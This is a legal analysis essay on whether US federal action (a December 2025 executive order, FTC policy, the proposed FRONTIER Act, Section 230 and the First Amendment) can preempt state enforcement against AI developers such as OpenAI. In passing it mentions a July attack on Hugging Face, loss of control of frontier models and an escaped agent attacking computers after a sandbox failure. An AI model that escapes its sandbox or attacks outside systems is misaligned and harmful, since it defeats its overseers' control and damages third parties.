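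A president can't preempt state law just by signing an order, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws and treaties. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas didn't have to obey, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it.

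### The December 2025 order and its task force

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not overturn any state law itself, so the task force has to persuade judges to do so. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

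The administration first targeted Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they weren't its only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law in 2025.

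In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time in a federal lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's opinion but is not binding.

As far as is publicly known, no court has struck down a state AI law at the task force's request, and the department has neither sued over SB 53 nor tried to stop a state's case against OpenAI. Without a federal statute that preempts the state laws at issue, the department would probably have to rely on the Constitution. The Supreme Court weakened the most obvious constitutional argument, which is based on the Commerce Clause, in 2023.

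The Justice Department created another task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The group's job is to enforce the law against people who misuse AI, not to challenge the states.

The executive order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deception preempts state AI laws. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive people if it makes the company alter a model's truthful answers, for example to avoid discrimination. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement along these lines. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the proposed statement singled out the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed.

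EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. This is too broad as a general rule, because some FTC regulations have displaced state laws. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state consumer-protection laws. The theory would also give OpenAI little help in the states' deception cases, because the states want the company to be more truthful.

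### Attempts in Congress since 2025

Republicans in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans were circulating similar language that they wanted to put in the annual defense bill.

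On 25 November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the defense-bill provision. They argued that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new ones to address AI's risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’*, 2025). The signatories included Republicans from Idaho, Kansas and Utah. Of the ten states that later sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, only Arizona, Idaho and Kansas signed. Congress left the provision out of the final bill, and Trump issued his executive order that December.

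In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was offering to support other technology bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on 12 June that the negotiators had no agreement or text. No deal from those talks is publicly known.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft exempted laws of "general applicability", but the law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that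 the bill could preempt the states' frontier AI laws.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026)).

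On 19 November, Trahan called for a change to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Courts would then have to decide which law is more protective. That could be difficult if, for instance, a state set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but required companies to report fewer of them.

### Which state powers would survive the FRONTIER Act

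Under the July text, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, laws protecting minors, and rules on how other businesses use AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The sponsors say the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, which suggests that it covers existing laws too, though California could argue that its 2025 obligations aren't "new".

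The table applies the July text to the attorneys general's main powers.

| Power | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| Preservation demands and subpoenas under general laws | Yes |
| Consumer-protection suits over ChatGPT's advertising | Yes, because these laws apply to every business |
| Claims about harm to children | Yes, the bill expressly protects laws on this subject |
| Public nuisance and negligence claims | Probably, as generally applicable law |
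| Supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably, because employment is not one of the three areas |
| SB 53's and the RAISE Act's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| An Unfair Competition Law claim based on a violation of SB 53 | Doubtful, because it would enforce SB 53 indirectly |
| A court order requiring an outside evaluator to approve new models | Doubtful, because the bill also restricts state orders on third-party audits |

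The last row matters most to Texas and Florida, which want independent checks on OpenAI's new models. They could argue they are enforcing ordinary consumer law, but an order requiring one developer to submit its models to an auditor looks a lot like the kind of obligation the bill forbids.

Even a state law that the FRONTIER Act preserves could be preempted if it conflicted with federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though Congress had expressly preserved state lawsuits, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary decided to let OpenAI continue, the company could argue that a Florida judge's order to stop would undermine that decision.

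In return, the attorneys general would get a federal law to enforce. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. That definition would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 apparently did not cover.

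The US attorney general could take over these federal-law cases. While a federal lawsuit was pending, a state could not file a case under the act over the same violations, and a judge would have to pause any such case already under way. The pause would end if the federal case were dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A weak federal settlement could therefore end a strong state case. This rule wouldn't affect a state's suits under its own consumer-protection law.

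### Who wrote ChatGPT's answer?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider." It overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal ones, so it can block an attorney general's case as well as a private plaintiff's.

Section 230 gives immunity only for information provided by "another" content provider, and the dispute over chatbots is about that word. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so OpenAI has no immunity for ChatGPT's answers if it helps to create them.

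OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines other people's text and that users determine the answers by what they ask. This argument would be good if ChatGPT quoted a web page word for word, but it is much weaker when the model composes a new reply to a suicidal teenager. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied Section 230 immunity to a website that made people seeking housing answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had helped develop the allegedly illegal content. A chatbot contributes far more to its replies than that site's questionnaire contributed to its users' answers.

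Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that it might not protect content written by AI. Neither view binds a court. The text of the statute favors the states, but no federal appeals court is publicly known to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

The states could still win many of their claims even if a court extended Section 230 immunity to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, so Section 230 doesn't protect it from a claim that it falsely called ChatGPT safe for teenagers. The statute also doesn't protect every design choice. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed car crash, alleging that Snapchat had encouraged speeding with a filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court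 let the case proceed because it concerned Snap's own design, not anyone's post. Section 230 wouldn't apply to most claims about the Hugging Face attack, since breaking into a server isn't publishing.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

If a chatbot's answers are speech under the First Amendment, a state needs a much stronger reason to punish or restrict them. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case over a boy's suicide. Judge Anne Conway declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not adequately explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

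In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a satirist who had used AI to make a fake campaign video challenged California laws restricting deceptive AI content about elections. A federal judge struck down one law under the First Amendment and another under Section 230. The case concerned people who use AI to express themselves, so it doesn't settle whether a model's answer is speech when no human chose its message.

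Users' right to receive information is a better basis for First Amendment protection than any right of the model. A person who asks ChatGPT to explain a political theory has the same interest in the answer as someone reading about it in a book. OpenAI can also argue that it makes expressive choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way. A state can reply that nobody at the company intended, or even saw, the message that caused harm.

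A court could accept that ChatGPT's answers are speech and still let most of the states' cases continue. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so OpenAI has little First Amendment defense against a claim that its own safety promises were false.

A free speech defense would help OpenAI more against claims about bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who had relied on a book and then needed liver transplants sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, partly to avoid discouraging publishers from spreading ideas. But the publisher had neither written nor investigated the book, whereas OpenAI builds and tests the system that produces its answers.

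Florida's and Texas's requests to keep minors off ChatGPT raise a more serious First Amendment problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court let Texas require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But that case concerned material children have no right to see, while a ban on minors using ChatGPT would also stop them from using it to read about history or politics, which they have a right to do. An order to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations would be much easier to defend than a complete ban.

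### Forced disclosure and xAI's challenge

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. A state can usually require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its products, but it needs a stronger justification to make the business give an opinion.

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a law that requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the state was compelling it to speak and taking its property.

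xAI lost the first round. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it would probably win. The company had described its secrets too generally for the judge to conclude that the law would expose them. This was a preliminary ruling, and no final judgment is publicly known.

SB 53 could face a similar challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism, because that forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that describing a model's catastrophic risks also requires a contested opinion. California could answer that developers write their own frameworks and report on their own products. That makes SB 53 easier to defend than the social media law, but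 a court could still strike it down.

A subpoena is different because it mostly demands existing records. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that producing a server log forces it to express an opinion.

### Orders against AI development

Judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a public nuisance law that officials had used to shut down a newspaper that accused them of corruption. OpenAI could cite the decision if a state used nuisance law to stop it from releasing a model.

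The comparison to speech is weak for an unsafe hacking test. Some courts have recognized computer code as speech but still let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the software's function rather than any idea it conveyed. A judge who ordered OpenAI to repair its sandbox would likewise be trying to prevent break-ins rather than suppress an opinion.

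The broader an order is, the more it looks like a restraint on speech. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until the company meets specific safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Florida's request to stop all new models until they have independent guardrails would delay models people would use for writing and research. Its request to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language is narrower in practice but directly regulates words, so Florida would have to show that a less restrictive remedy, such as a clear notice, would not work.

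### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC wanted records on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top executives testify about their products.

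An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said the investigation concerned possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had opened its inquiry that summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covered the research group METR. Curi expected demands to outside AI organizations to follow.

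The FTC is therefore trying the same legal theory as Arizona and Iowa, that unsafe testing can violate consumer law. If it won a ruling that federal law covers such tests, the states could cite it, because many follow federal decisions when interpreting their own statutes.

An FTC investigation or lawsuit doesn't generally stop a state from suing under its own law. The FTC and states often bring cases together, and a company's settlement with the FTC doesn't bind states that didn't join it. A few federal statutes do restrict parallel suits. For example, a state can't start a case against a company under the federal children's privacy law while the FTC is suing that company over the same violation. This rule probably wouldn't block Florida's claim, which is under the state's own consumer statute.

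The states can also seek money that the FTC often can't. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from using one of its main court powers to get refunds for consumers directly. The FTC also usually can't collect a penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act unless the company violated a specific rule or earlier order. Florida and Iowa can seek penalties for a first violation.

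### One national rule or state enforcement

The Trump White House and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one set of federal rules for developers. Their argument is strongest for internal testing, because an escaped agent can attack a computer in any state. A federal agency could hire experts and examine classified evidence that few state offices could handle. Having to work out several states' reporting rules would also delay a developer that has just lost control of a model.

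EPIC, Public Citizen and many attorneys general want the states to keep their powers. Bonta argued in November 2025 that AI is changing quickly and states must be able to protect people while Congress works on the problem. Public Citizen says the federal government has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, 2026). States have kept legislating despite Trump's warning (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026).

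Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Her criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act's July text, which would prevent states from requiring more in the three areas even if the federal rules proved inadequate. It wouldn't apply to a version with floor preemption, which would let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

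Supporting federal rules doesn't require supporting preemption. The Minnesota Attorney General joined the 36-member coalition against the defense-bill provision, and ten months later he and 25 colleagues asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately. National minimum standards that both federal and state officials could enforce would meet most of the concerns on each side. Companies would still have to comply with stricter state laws, but states could still protect their residents if a federal administration chose not to enforce the standards.
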